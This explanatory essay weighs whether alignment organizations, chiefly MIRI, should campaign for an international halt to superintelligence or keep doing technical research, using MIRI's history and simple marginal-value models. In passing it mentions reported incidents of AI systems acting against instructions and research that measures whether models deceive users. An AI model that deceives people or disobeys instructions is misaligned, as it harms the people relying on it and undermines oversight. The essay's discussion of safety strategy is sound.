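# Whether alignment organizations do more good by campaigning for a halt to AI development than by continuing technical research

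## What is the choice, and how did alignment organizations come to face it?

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers, or humanity, intend. A few nonprofits began this work years before any AI system could hold a conversation, because their founders expected machines to become more intelligent than humans and feared that nobody would know how to control them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, describes itself as the first of these organizations. In 2023 it began to prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, and it now campaigns for governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Other alignment organizations share much of its concern but have stuck to research.

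Much of today's alignment research consists of experiments on existing models, such as training a language model in a certain way and measuring whether it then deceives its users. Foundational research is theoretical and concerns what agency, goals and reasoning are. It includes agent foundations, a field whose typical problems are how a system could reason about a world that contains the system itself, or whether it would keep its goals while rewriting its own code. MIRI's best-known technical work is foundational research.

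Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though campaigners define it in slightly different ways. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines it as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, such as economic, scientific and military activity, so its definition concerns power as much as test scores. A system that outdid every mathematician at proofs but could not run a company would not meet either definition. In older documents in the field, "smarter-than-human AI" and AGI (artificial general intelligence) refer to roughly the same danger.

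### Halt, pause and pacing

People who want AI development to go more slowly want quite different things, and newspapers tend to run them together.

A halt is an enforced, international stop to work towards superintelligence, with no fixed end date, though it need not be permanent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* includes the full text. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the conservative commentator Steve Bannon. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the proposal was not a ban or a moratorium in the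 usual sense, because it only required adequate safety measures first. In practice the difference may be small, because nobody knows when, or whether, scientists would reach such a consensus.

A pause is a stop that is temporary, or that covers only one company or country. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. More recently, the AI company Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, meaning development of the most capable AI systems at a given time. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) quotes this passage with approval. Anthropic was asking for much less than a halt, because the stop it described is temporary and it wanted the ability to pause, not a pause now.

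Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a three-step plan for it in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training, and he expected progress to still look fast. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit the same kind of evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI endorsed it in three words and named no policy.

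Two months earlier, 1,224 employees of AI companies had signed a letter that used the same vocabulary for an even more modest request. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools that would make it possible to pace automated AI development later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, attributed much of the letter's success to this restraint, since people could sign it without believing it was time to intervene or holding any particular view of the risk.

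These distinctions affect what a campaigner can claim as progress. A company head who supports pacing can go on training larger models, and a senator who supports an option to pause has not supported using it. But Amodei and the advocates of a halt both value delay for what people could do with the extra time, and both give alignment research high priority. Amodei has in mind an extra year or two, in which researchers would learn from current models, while MIRI wants the delay to last as long as necessary.

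### How MIRI became a research organization

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into this assumption, he concluded that it was completely wrong. By about 2003 the institute had turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem, which came to be called "alignment" more than a decade later.

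From about 2006 to 2012 the institute still worked less on technical research than on building a community of people who might care about such risks. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and morality, and the online forum LessWrong grew out of them. The institute also co-founded and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Research became its main focus only in 2013, the year it took its present name. On its website, MIRI describes the next five years as a period of foundational mathematical work, workshops that brought in researchers from other fields, and a programme that funded similar workshops around the world.

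In 2017 MIRI's leaders grew more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive soon and added research directions that relied much more on engineering. By December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, was reporting that this push had largely failed. MIRI began to cut back its alignment research around then. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting its existing research on a smaller scale, debating with other alignment researchers and writing down its bleak view of the situation. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls a post of 1 April 2022 in which Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity".

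During those years, MIRI's leaders placed more hope in a technical solution than in governments. They thought the field had made little of the progress it needed, but the difficulty of enacting and enforcing an international agreement seemed obvious to them. The later change therefore reversed a ranking they had considered and held for years. It was also one of several changes of course, and MIRI's 2024 update says that the institute should simply drop an old, "stereotypical" MIRI strategy if it turns out to be wrong. By that chronology, research had been the main activity for a little under half of the institute's life, which weakens the claim, from critics or admirers, that MIRI abandoned its purpose.

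### The change of 2023 and the announcement of January 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Both impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and made them think it more plausible that a dangerous system could be built with few or no further technical advances.

The public's reaction surprised them more. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, under an enforceable international agreement. The article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and, according to Harlan Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, led to questions at a White House press briefing. Hinton and Bengio spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed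 a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a closed forum in the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking those present how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

*Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023), prepared for that forum, still introduced MIRI to the senators as a research nonprofit that studies the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. Some weeks later, in January 2024, Bourgon published the update announcing the new strategy. It set out three objectives, in this order.

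1. Policy: to raise the probability that the major governments agree internationally to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until humanity understands the relevant phenomena far better and can keep such systems out of the hands of malicious or careless people.
2. Communications: to share MIRI's view of the situation with a broad audience. MIRI regarded this chiefly as a means to the policy objective.
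3. Research: to go on investing in a portfolio of research, including both alignment research and work in support of the other two objectives.

Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It also thought that public and government opinion had turned out to be open to change, which made an agreement among governments, once hardly worth considering, a little less unlikely.

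The first reason depends on timelines, which are estimates of when superintelligence, or AI able to automate AI research, will exist. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023 about when AGI would arrive, the median answer was nine years, the mean was 14.6, and one researcher answered 52. Nine years is not absurdly short for a scientific field, so the argument also depends on MIRI's claims that alignment is very hard and that most of the people working on it were avoiding the hard part. The second reason rested at that time on real changes in attention, shown by page views, invitations and the tone of a hearing, but not on any policy.

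The two reasons also support each other less than they may seem to. Someone might agree that opinion could now be shifted and still expect researchers to solve alignment in time, which would make a halt much less urgent. A member of MIRI's staff conceded this in the discussion under the announcement, writing that they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that the field would fail to solve alignment in time.

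### What MIRI kept of research

MIRI continued to do research after the update. It kept its agent foundations team at the same size without trying to expand it, and later parted with the team. In 2024 the institute also set up a technical governance group to do technical work on how a halt or other rules could be monitored and enforced, for instance by tracking the specialized chips on which AI companies train their models. The group began with two people, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and planned to grow to between five and eight within the year. Its first tasks included finding weak points in AI companies' own safety policies, answering regulators' requests for comment and advising policymakers.

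Opinions on alignment research varied within the institute. The general view was that it would probably not succeed unless policy first gave the field more time. Soares and Yudkowsky went further. They thought humans should not try to align superintelligence at all with their current cognitive ability, but should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and then leave the problem to the enhanced people. They did not see a halt mainly as a way to give today's alignment researchers a few more years.

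Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new order of priorities in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted that MIRI could contribute to a push for regulation in the short term, but thought research was its "greater comparative advantage" over the medium and long term, and she wanted to hire more people for experimental work. She argued that government scientists, regulators and decision makers in AI companies would respond to strong technical evidence of the risk, and that such evidence was scarcer than philosophical argument addressed to the public. She also expected that, over the next one to three years, influencing companies and building a scientific consensus would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation. Much of the work she proposed, such as determining which measurements a safety standard should use, would also have served policy.

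### From "shut it down" to a global halt

In May 2024, MIRI published a second document, written by Gretta Duleba, who managed its communications. It stated MIRI's aim more bluntly than in January. MIRI wanted to persuade the most powerful governments to "shut down" frontier AI development everywhere while there was still time. Duleba reasoned that legislators normally trade concessions, and that a law strong enough to prevent extinction would not survive the trading. She thought legislators would pass and enforce such a law only if they came to believe, personally, that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI therefore chose to speak plainly to policymakers, their advisers and the general public, and to keep talking with technical experts so that somebody would hold its arguments to a high standard. It decided against organizing protests and building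 demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour, which it thought other groups could do better.

In the same document, MIRI made a smaller request for the period before governments were ready to stop AI development. It asked governments and AI companies to build an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power, and workable procedures for using them, that would be sufficient to halt any dangerous project later. The employees of AI companies made a similar request in July 2026, though they wanted the tools to pace AI development rather than halt it.

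By December 2024, MIRI's account of itself had also changed. It wrote in a status report that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that an extinction-scale catastrophe was extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research. On its 2026 website, MIRI goes further and says that its efforts failed to prevent the current emergency. It states on the home page that survival depends on a globally coordinated and collectively enforced moratorium on superintelligence, "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary". On the page about the organization, it calls for stopping all AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, which, read literally, would cover much more than superintelligence.

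MIRI's activities in 2026 fit that description. They include a daily news and commentary service, an opinion article in the Washington newspaper *The Hill* calling on the US government to lead a global halt, and a summary for general readers of a sample treaty published in late 2025 that shows how countries might carry out a halt. MIRI still publishes technical papers, but they are about governance; the team had six accepted for a workshop at a large machine learning conference that summer. In the autumn MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, calls from company heads and employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents in which AI systems had acted against instructions.

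### The question

MIRI is the clearest case because it has pursued both technical research and a halt. Many organizations in the debate never had to choose. ControlAI and PauseAI exist to campaign and had no research programme to give up. In *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI asks visitors to help prohibit the development of superintelligence. PauseAI's argument in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* draws on warnings from scientists and the heads of AI companies. Other groups do technical research, such as Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does experimental work on AI safety. MIRI has often sent Redwood researchers who did not fit MIRI's own unusual requirements.

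An organization with alignment expertise has to decide how to use its next unit of effort, such as money for one more salary or a year of a skilled employee's time. It could use this for alignment research or for halt advocacy, which covers public communication, lobbying and the drafting of laws or treaties meant to bring about a halt. The question is which would do more good, given what other people are already doing. Economists call the good done by this additional effort its marginal value, as opposed to the average value of all campaigning or all research. The sums are modest by the standards of the industry. MIRI, for example, spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. No such organization will determine by itself whether the world gets a treaty or a solution to alignment, and a sensible answer for the next employee it hires or reassigns may not hold for the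 twentieth.

Technical governance research complicates the choice because it uses researchers' skills to serve campaigners' goals. An organization can stop doing alignment research and move to other research, as MIRI largely has. It can also divide its staff between alignment research and campaigning, as MIRI's three 2024 objectives allowed.

Whether a halt would be good is a separate question from whether alignment organizations should campaign for one. A person can strongly favour a halt and still think that an alignment organization should do research, because campaigners are easier to find than people who can do foundational work, or because a halt would be of little use if nobody worked on alignment while it lasted. Someone can also prefer campaigning for a treaty without being hopeful about getting one. MIRI wrote in January 2024 that its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed,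 but it chose them because every other plan it knew of, including alignment research, seemed even less likely to work.

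## How can the value of campaigning and of research be compared?

Choosing between plans that will probably fail, as MIRI did, can still be sensible, because a plan's overall chance of success does not determine whether an organization should hire its next employee to work on it. The organization has to estimate how much its own extra effort would change each plan's chance of success, and how much better the world would be if that plan succeeded.

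### Marginal value, neglectedness and counterfactual effect

Marginal value usually falls as a project grows, because people tend to do the cheapest and most promising things first. In ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour guess that $50 million a year would give the group about a 10% chance of securing an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), and $500 million a year about a 30% chance. If its chance with no money is zero, the first $50 million adds an average of 0.2 percentage points per million dollars of annual budget, and the next $450 million adds about 0.04 points per million. A donor who judged a late gift by the early average would overrate it more than fourfold. Miotti and colleagues say that the probabilities are mostly gut feeling, so the decline in marginal value is more useful than the probabilities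 themselves.

Neglectedness means how little money and labour a problem already receives. It tends to raise marginal value, since more of the easy tasks remain undone. A common rule of thumb is that marginal value is inversely proportional to current spending, so a dollar does ten times as much good in a field with a tenth of the money. This holds exactly if benefits grow with the logarithm of spending. If m dollars do k·ln(m) of good, the next dollar does k/m. But k differs between fields and can't be inferred from neglectedness, since a field such as perpetual motion machines can be highly neglected and still have a k of zero.

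The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a team publishes a result three months before its rivals would have, its counterfactual effect is that the world gets the result three months sooner. The effect of campaigning is harder to estimate, because a halt may come only after a warning shot, a serious AI incident short of catastrophe that changes what people and governments believe about the danger. One forum commenter on MIRI's plans doubted that advocacy would matter at the margin in that case, since the incident itself would create the consensus. Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI argue in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that a shock opens only a brief window, and that a movement has to exist beforehand to use it. The disagreement is about whether frightened governments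 would stop AI development or pass something much weaker if nobody had prepared them.

### The next unit of effort

A small model makes the comparison more exact. Let h be the chance that governments impose a halt, s the chance of a good outcome without a halt, and t the chance of a good outcome with one. The overall chance of a good outcome is

P = h·t + (1 − h)·s

Suppose an organization has one more unit of effort to spend, such as an employee's year. Spending it on campaigning raises the probability of a halt, h, by a small amount, a. A halt improves the outlook from s to t, so the unit is worth a·(t − s). Spending it on research instead raises s by b and t by c, so the unit is worth (1 − h)·b + h·c. The amounts b and c differ because some research is useful only if there is time to finish it.

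This model is the author's own illustration, and the numbers below are assumptions, not estimates. The two columns represent two people who both think a halt has a 5% chance (h = 0.05) and that one unit of campaigning would raise it by 0.1 percentage points (a = 0.001), to 5.1%.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome without a halt (s) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Chance of a good outcome with a halt (t) | 0.60 | 0.85 |
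| Amount by which research raises s (b) | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Amount by which research raises t (c) | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Value of a unit of campaigning | 0.0005 | 0.00015 |
| Value of a unit of research | 0.00024 | 0.0005 |

The pessimist and the optimist agree about politics but reach opposite conclusions. For the pessimist, campaigning is worth 0.001 × 0.50 = 0.0005 and research is worth 0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00024, so campaigning is worth about twice as much. For the optimist, campaigning is worth 0.001 × 0.15 = 0.00015 and research is worth 0.0005, so research is worth more than three times as much.

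The pessimist should campaign if a is above 0.00048, which is the value of research divided by t − s. For the optimist the break-even is about 0.0033, seven times as high. The values of a, b and c are probably all too large for a single employee. If each of 600 researchers added 0.0005 to s every year, the chance of success would rise by 30 percentage points a year, and nobody believes it rises that fast. By ControlAI's guesses, an a of 0.001 would cost half a million dollars of annual budget at the early average rate and more than $2 million at the later one. But the choice depends only on the ratios between a, b and c, so dividing all three by ten would not change the ranking.

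A treaty or a solution to alignment is closer to a threshold than to a quantity, so most extra salaries will change nothing and a few may decide the result. Because nobody can tell in advance which ones will, a and b are small averages over all those cases.

A low s is not enough to favour campaigning. If the pessimist thought a halt would mostly be wasted, and put t at 0.15 instead of 0.60, campaigning would be worth only 0.00005, about a fifth of the value of research. If the pessimist kept t at 0.60 but accepted the optimist's view of how productive research is, the two options would tie at 0.0005. The pessimist's case therefore requires both that people would use a halt well and that research is unproductive without one. The values of b and t − s cannot be derived from a formula because they depend on the state of the science and on what would happen during a halt.

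The value of research also changes with h, whereas the value of campaigning, a·(t − s), does not. If a halt became likely, c would count for more, because researchers would probably have time for their slower projects. If a stays the same, research overtakes campaigning on the pessimist's numbers once h passes 37.5%. So an organization whose campaigning raised h enough might have a good reason to return to research before any treaty existed.

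### When campaigning backfires

If campaigning makes a halt less likely, a is negative and each unit of campaigning does harm. With a = −0.001, the pessimist loses 0.0005 and the optimist 0.00015, so the people who most want a halt also lose the most from a clumsy campaign. Even an unlikely backfire can change the decision. Suppose a unit of campaigning moves h up or down by 0.001. For the pessimist to favor campaigning, it must then help at least 74% of the time, because below that the average a is under 0.00048.

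A commenter on the essay by da Rui and Fournes relayed a fear that outsiders would co-opt a mass movement, leaving AI companies more entrenched or China alone in the lead. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety work for the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, believes that much past advocacy did backfire, because people who heard how important AI would be concluded that they should build it first. He proposes stressing that misaligned AI would be dangerous whoever built it. He also found in earlier research that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, and infers that milder kinds of advocacy are unlikely to do harm, though he admits he has no direct evidence for that inference. He is most troubled that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and he does not understand why they think so.

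Campaigning can also affect s, the chance of a good outcome if no halt comes. It might lead to ordinary safety laws, or it might turn AI companies against the people who advise them on safety. When h is 5%, changes in s get 95% of the weight. A unit of campaigning that lowered s by just 0.0003 would no longer be worth more than research, even to the pessimist. One that raised s by 0.0004 would be worth slightly more than research to the optimist, who expects little benefit from a halt. Research can also change h, if technical evidence persuades governments as Thiergart expected, so the two activities are less separate than the model assumes.

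### What a year of delay is worth

Some people in the field compare the two activities by how much alignment research gets done before superintelligence arrives, rather than by probabilities. In 2022 Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez recommended that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on "buying time", up from about 20% by their estimate. Their examples were conversations with researchers at AI companies, tests that would reveal dangerous behaviour in a model, and papers that turned abstract worries into experiments. They were not proposing a halt, but their main argument also applies to one. A one-year delay gives the whole field an extra year, whereas a researcher who continues technical research adds only one person's work.

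They thought the years just before superintelligence would be the most valuable to extend. The field would be larger by then and would understand the problem better, and AI assistants might make a year of research five to ten times as productive. They also suspected that the best alignment researchers were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. If so, a median researcher could do more good by gaining the best researchers another month than by working alongside them.

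Wasil posted the same essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can, under the title *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022). A commenter, Emrik, turned the argument into a break-even rule. Suppose 300 people do alignment research at the same rate. Each does 1/300 of the work, so a year of campaigning by one of them breaks even if it delays superintelligence by 1/300 of a year, or a little over a day. With 600 researchers, the break-even delay is about 15 hours.

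That bar is higher than it sounds, because meeting it would require one person to delay an entire industry by a day. Another commenter, Linch, pointed out that perhaps 30,000 people were working to make AI more capable, a hundred times the number working on alignment. Emrik replied that this cancels out, because the speed of capabilities work limits the time available to both campaigners and researchers. Linch then made what I think is a better argument than the original objection. AI companies would gladly adopt a cheap solution to alignment, but they would resist being told to stop, and the resistance grows with the number of people who have a stake in continuing.

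Emrik later became much less optimistic about buying time. The commenters also disagreed about which activity was riskier. Max Clarke argued that a failed attempt to slow AI, unlike failed alignment research, could spoil later cooperation with mainstream researchers. RobertM replied that work intended to help alignment had often made AI more capable, and gave OpenAI as the leading example. That effect would make b negative in the first model.

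Emrik's rule counts hours of research, regardless of what they achieve. In the forum discussion of MIRI's decision to part with its agent foundations team, a commenter objected that a year's delay has little point if nobody does useful alignment research during it. The commenter proposed maximizing the product of the delay and the rate of alignment insights. Taken literally, this product leaves out the research that people will do in the years that remain even without a delay, but that research is easy to include.

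Say that superintelligence is T years away if nobody campaigns, and that the field would gain d more years if everybody did. A share x of the field's effort goes to campaigning and buys d·x years. The rest, 1 − x, goes to research for as long as there is time. The total amount of research, in years of the whole field's work, is

(T + d·x)(1 − x)

The derivative with respect to x is d − T − 2d·x. It equals zero at x = (d − T)/(2d), which is the best share as long as T is below d. If T is equal to d or greater, the best share is zero. With d = 10, again purely as an illustration, the results are:

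| Years left without campaigning (T) | Best share for campaigning | Research at that share | Research with no campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 3.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 25% | 5.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |

Shorter timelines favour campaigning here because there is less research to give up. When one year is left, moving the first 1% of the field into campaigning loses a hundredth of a year's research but gives everyone else an extra tenth of a year to work. When ten years are left, the loss equals the gain. The best split between campaigning and research triples the total amount of research when one year is left, but adds only an eighth when five years are left.

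In this model, the best share for campaigning never exceeds one half, however short the timeline, because extra years have no value if nobody is left to do research in them. The 40–60% that Larsen and colleagues recommended is therefore close to or above the limit. They expected AGI in 5 to 15 years, and at T = 5 a share of 40% would be best only if d were 25 years. But they also gave more weight to later years, which has the same effect as raising d, so their advice is less extreme than it looks.

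The result for short timelines fails if laws and treaties also need years. If no campaign can produce a binding halt in less than three years, campaigning achieves nothing at T = 1, and the best share of effort to spend on it falls from 45% to zero. The best share jumps to 35% at T = 3 and declines from there. This version of the model therefore doesn't support a slow legislative campaign if superintelligence is expected next year, though an emergency measure might still be worth pursuing. Research has delays too, since a hundred people could not solve in one year some problems that take ten people ten years. The model also fixes the split between campaigning and research for the whole period, but in practice people could campaign first and do research once they had gained more time.

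### Why one organization need not copy the field's split

Even if 25% of the field should campaign, a single organization may do more good by putting all its staff on one job than by splitting them in that proportion. Suppose 100 people in a field of 1,000 campaign. A ten-person organization is too small to change the balance much, so moving its tenth person to campaigning is worth nearly as much as moving its first. If its staff are equally good at both jobs, all ten should therefore campaign, whereas they should all do research if 300 people already campaign. Which organizations should move depends on who is better at which job and on whether others are about to move too, since twenty organizations reacting to the same shortage could easily move too many people.

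There are reasons for one organization to do both campaigning and research, for example when campaigners need technical colleagues to check their claims. The formula leaves out these reasons because it doesn't cover how people work together.

### Which side is neglected?

The argument for moving people into campaigning usually starts with how few people already do it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the technical field has about 600 full-time equivalents and the non-technical field 500, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Non-technical work has grown faster and is hardly neglected on these figures, but most of it isn't campaigning. An earlier version of the count included think tanks, university institutes and government bodies such as the European AI Office, and classed only nine organizations, with 79 of the 489 non-technical staff, as advocacy. That is about one advocate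 for every eight technical staff. PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI together accounted for 35 of the 79.

Campaigners and alignment researchers are both few compared with the AI industry. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, estimates that research on AI capabilities receives about 100 times the investment that alignment does. Alignment research is therefore also neglected relative to AI development as a whole, and anyone arguing for campaigning has to show that campaigning is more neglected still.

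The often-quoted ratio of three researchers to every advocate comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who used LinkedIn data to compare governance researchers with governance advocates. The ratio may be a good reason for a think tank to write fewer reports, but it leaves out technical alignment researchers, so it has no bearing on whether MIRI should have kept its mathematicians.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled around mid-2026, estimates that eight funders gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025. Its forecasts for 2026, which include three funders that gave nothing in 2025, total about $1.8 billion. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of each total. Some grants appear twice, and the bulletin does not separate research from advocacy.

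The Counterfactual, a blog, makes a starker comparison. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical safety team directed $140 million, while the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group associated with the Center for AI Safety, spent $310,000. The AI industry spent $105 million lobbying the US federal government. Comparing a funder's whole technical programme with one group's budget exaggerates the gap, but other campaigners also have small budgets. Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, in more than 15 countries, and had money only until October 2026. They take this as a measure of how neglected their work is, but it could equally mean that funders looked at the work and expected little from it.

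The Counterfactual also argues that advertising, media production and election campaigns can absorb billions of dollars, while research cannot, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. Three grant investigators handled the $140 million, so grantmaking staff are scarce too. If this is right, an extra dollar now does little for research. But the same shortage of people makes an extra year of a capable researcher's time more valuable, and an alignment organization's main resource is its trained staff. A donor could reasonably fund campaigners while advising researchers to continue their research.

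### Dickens's case for advocacy

Dickens's review of 34 areas of work and 77 organizations makes the fullest case from neglectedness. According to its executive summary, prepared by Rethink Priorities, funding for carrying out safety policies, including advocacy, is less than 10% of the funding for research. Dickens is more careful in the main text, where he says he made no serious attempt to measure the two. He names seven groups that talk to policymakers about extinction risk and notes that some have at most one person doing so full-time.

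He set technical research aside, partly because other grantmakers already look for neglected research and partly because he did not think he was well placed to find it. The review can show that advocacy has promising opportunities, but it doesn't compare them with the best unfunded research.

His other arguments do not depend on headcounts. He puts the chance of transformative AI (AI that radically changes society) within five years at 25–75%, and thinks most current safety work would pay off best over two decades or more. He thinks work that could help sooner would be neglected even if the chance of short timelines were only 10%. He also thinks that both policy and technical research will probably fail to prevent extinction, but is more hopeful about policy, because he is fairly confident that alignment is nowhere near solved and much less sure what it would take to get good regulation.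 This is a reasonable argument about expected value, since a could be higher than b on average if a might be anywhere from negligible to large and b is reliably small. But a could also be negative, and he accepts the risk of backfire because, he argues, nobody can get a policy passed without advocating for it.

Dickens believes a moratorium on frontier AI development would be the best outcome for preventing extinction. Yet he did not include pushing directly for an international treaty among his four top projects. He saw little political will for it and wrote that he did not know how to do it. The two projects he recommended on extinction risk were talking to policymakers and drafting legislation, and neither depends on wanting a halt. Much of the advocacy he would fund could raise s through ordinary safety laws, even if h did not change.

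## Is alignment research too slow to matter in time?

Dickens doubts that alignment is anywhere near solved, and MIRI expects that the field won't solve it before superintelligence arrives. MIRI's claim rests on a forecast of when that will happen and a judgment of how fast alignment research moves, and someone can accept one without the other. Even if both are right, research could still matter if partial progress makes a good outcome more likely.

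### How much time is left

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028, about fifteen months from now. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company wrote that it was making strong progress towards this goal. By its own measurements, it had just met an earlier goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

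A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, since it is also meant to motivate staff and impress investors. But others name similar dates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reportedly gives automated AI research a 60% chance of arriving by 2028. To show the trend, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, cited a Claude model's 93.9% score on SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability, and wrote that most people he meets at the leading companies now code entirely through AI. By Anthropic's own measure, reported in Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, where leading means doing a task from start to finish under supervision.

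In *The Problem*, MIRI does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and says it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Soares, now MIRI's president, sees a greater than 50% chance that AI will cause human extinction in less than ten years. He told an interviewer that he has paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade. Mint, which reported the interview, puts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate for the same period at about 10% and that of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, at more than 10%.

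Soares's number reflects his views on how hard alignment is and whether governments will act, as well as his timeline. But if superintelligence is what would kill everyone, he must think it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Hinton could have the same timeline and reach 10% because he thinks alignment is easier.

These are all judgments, and they concern different events. Superintelligence may come years after an automated researcher that works under human supervision, or only months after if automated research speeds itself up. An organization planning its work might treat 2028 as a date by which conditions could have changed completely, and the early 2030s, where the median answer in MIRI's 2023 staff poll fell, as a middle estimate. A two-year research project begun now has a fair chance of finishing in time, but a fifteen-year project probably needs somebody to slow AI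 down.

### Why MIRI thinks the work cannot be hurried

Adding researchers does not always shorten a job. Soares gives an invented example in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 years of individual work. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that can be done in parallel, so 180 competent people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. If AGI is 24 years away, the field fails, even if it has finished the first 900 years of work and has thousands more researchers available.

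The 25-year lines represent conceptual work. Soares thought that many people could observe the behaviour of existing models at once, but that developing a theory of minds and goals could not be divided up in this way. He compared it to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, which he thought required somebody to withdraw for years and rebuild the concepts. He argued that in other fields, a new generation had to grow up with flawed concepts before anyone could replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years will not be enough, however large the field becomes. A related argument is that gifted newcomers to alignment tend to start their own research directions, so a team four times as large does not finish in a quarter of the time.

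MIRI now says alignment research could easily take "multiple generations of researchers". It also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help, because too few people can tell a workable proposal from a fatal one, and whoever ran the programme would have to pick them out from a crowd with strong incentives to oversell their ideas. Yudkowsky listed difficulties in *AGI Ruin* and argued that the field was not on course to overcome them in practice, on the first attempt that counted. He did not call any of them impossible for human scientists with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

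Soares's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption of 25 years. If AGI were five years away, a delay of one or two years would gain almost nothing on the slow lines, so his example supports a long halt but offers little support for pacing. And although one more experimenter adds nothing in the example, a person on one of the slow lines who stops for a year to campaign postpones the finish by a year, unless someone else takes over. Soares wrote the note to criticize researchers who advance AI capabilities and justify it by the alignment work they do along the way, not to promote campaigning. He wanted more people to work on theory in the style of agent foundations, and he called figuring out alignment "humanity's biggest hope".

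MIRI's own record gives it reason for pessimism. After the engineering-heavy programme that began in 2017, it made another push in 2020 and 2021. A MIRI staff member, giving a personal opinion in a forum discussion, described the later push as an ambitious project with many people working on a speculative idea, and said it had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". The staff member still thought it had been the right bet, and considered the agent foundations team a clear success for its time.

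MIRI is one small institute, so the failure of two of its research programmes is stronger evidence about its own ideas than about other groups' ideas. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether those ideas were poor or the problem was hard, because MIRI adopted a policy years ago of keeping its research private by default. The failures are still relevant to MIRI's own choice between campaigning and research, since an organization that has twice pursued its best idea and failed has reason to expect less from a third attempt.

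### The case against technical pessimism

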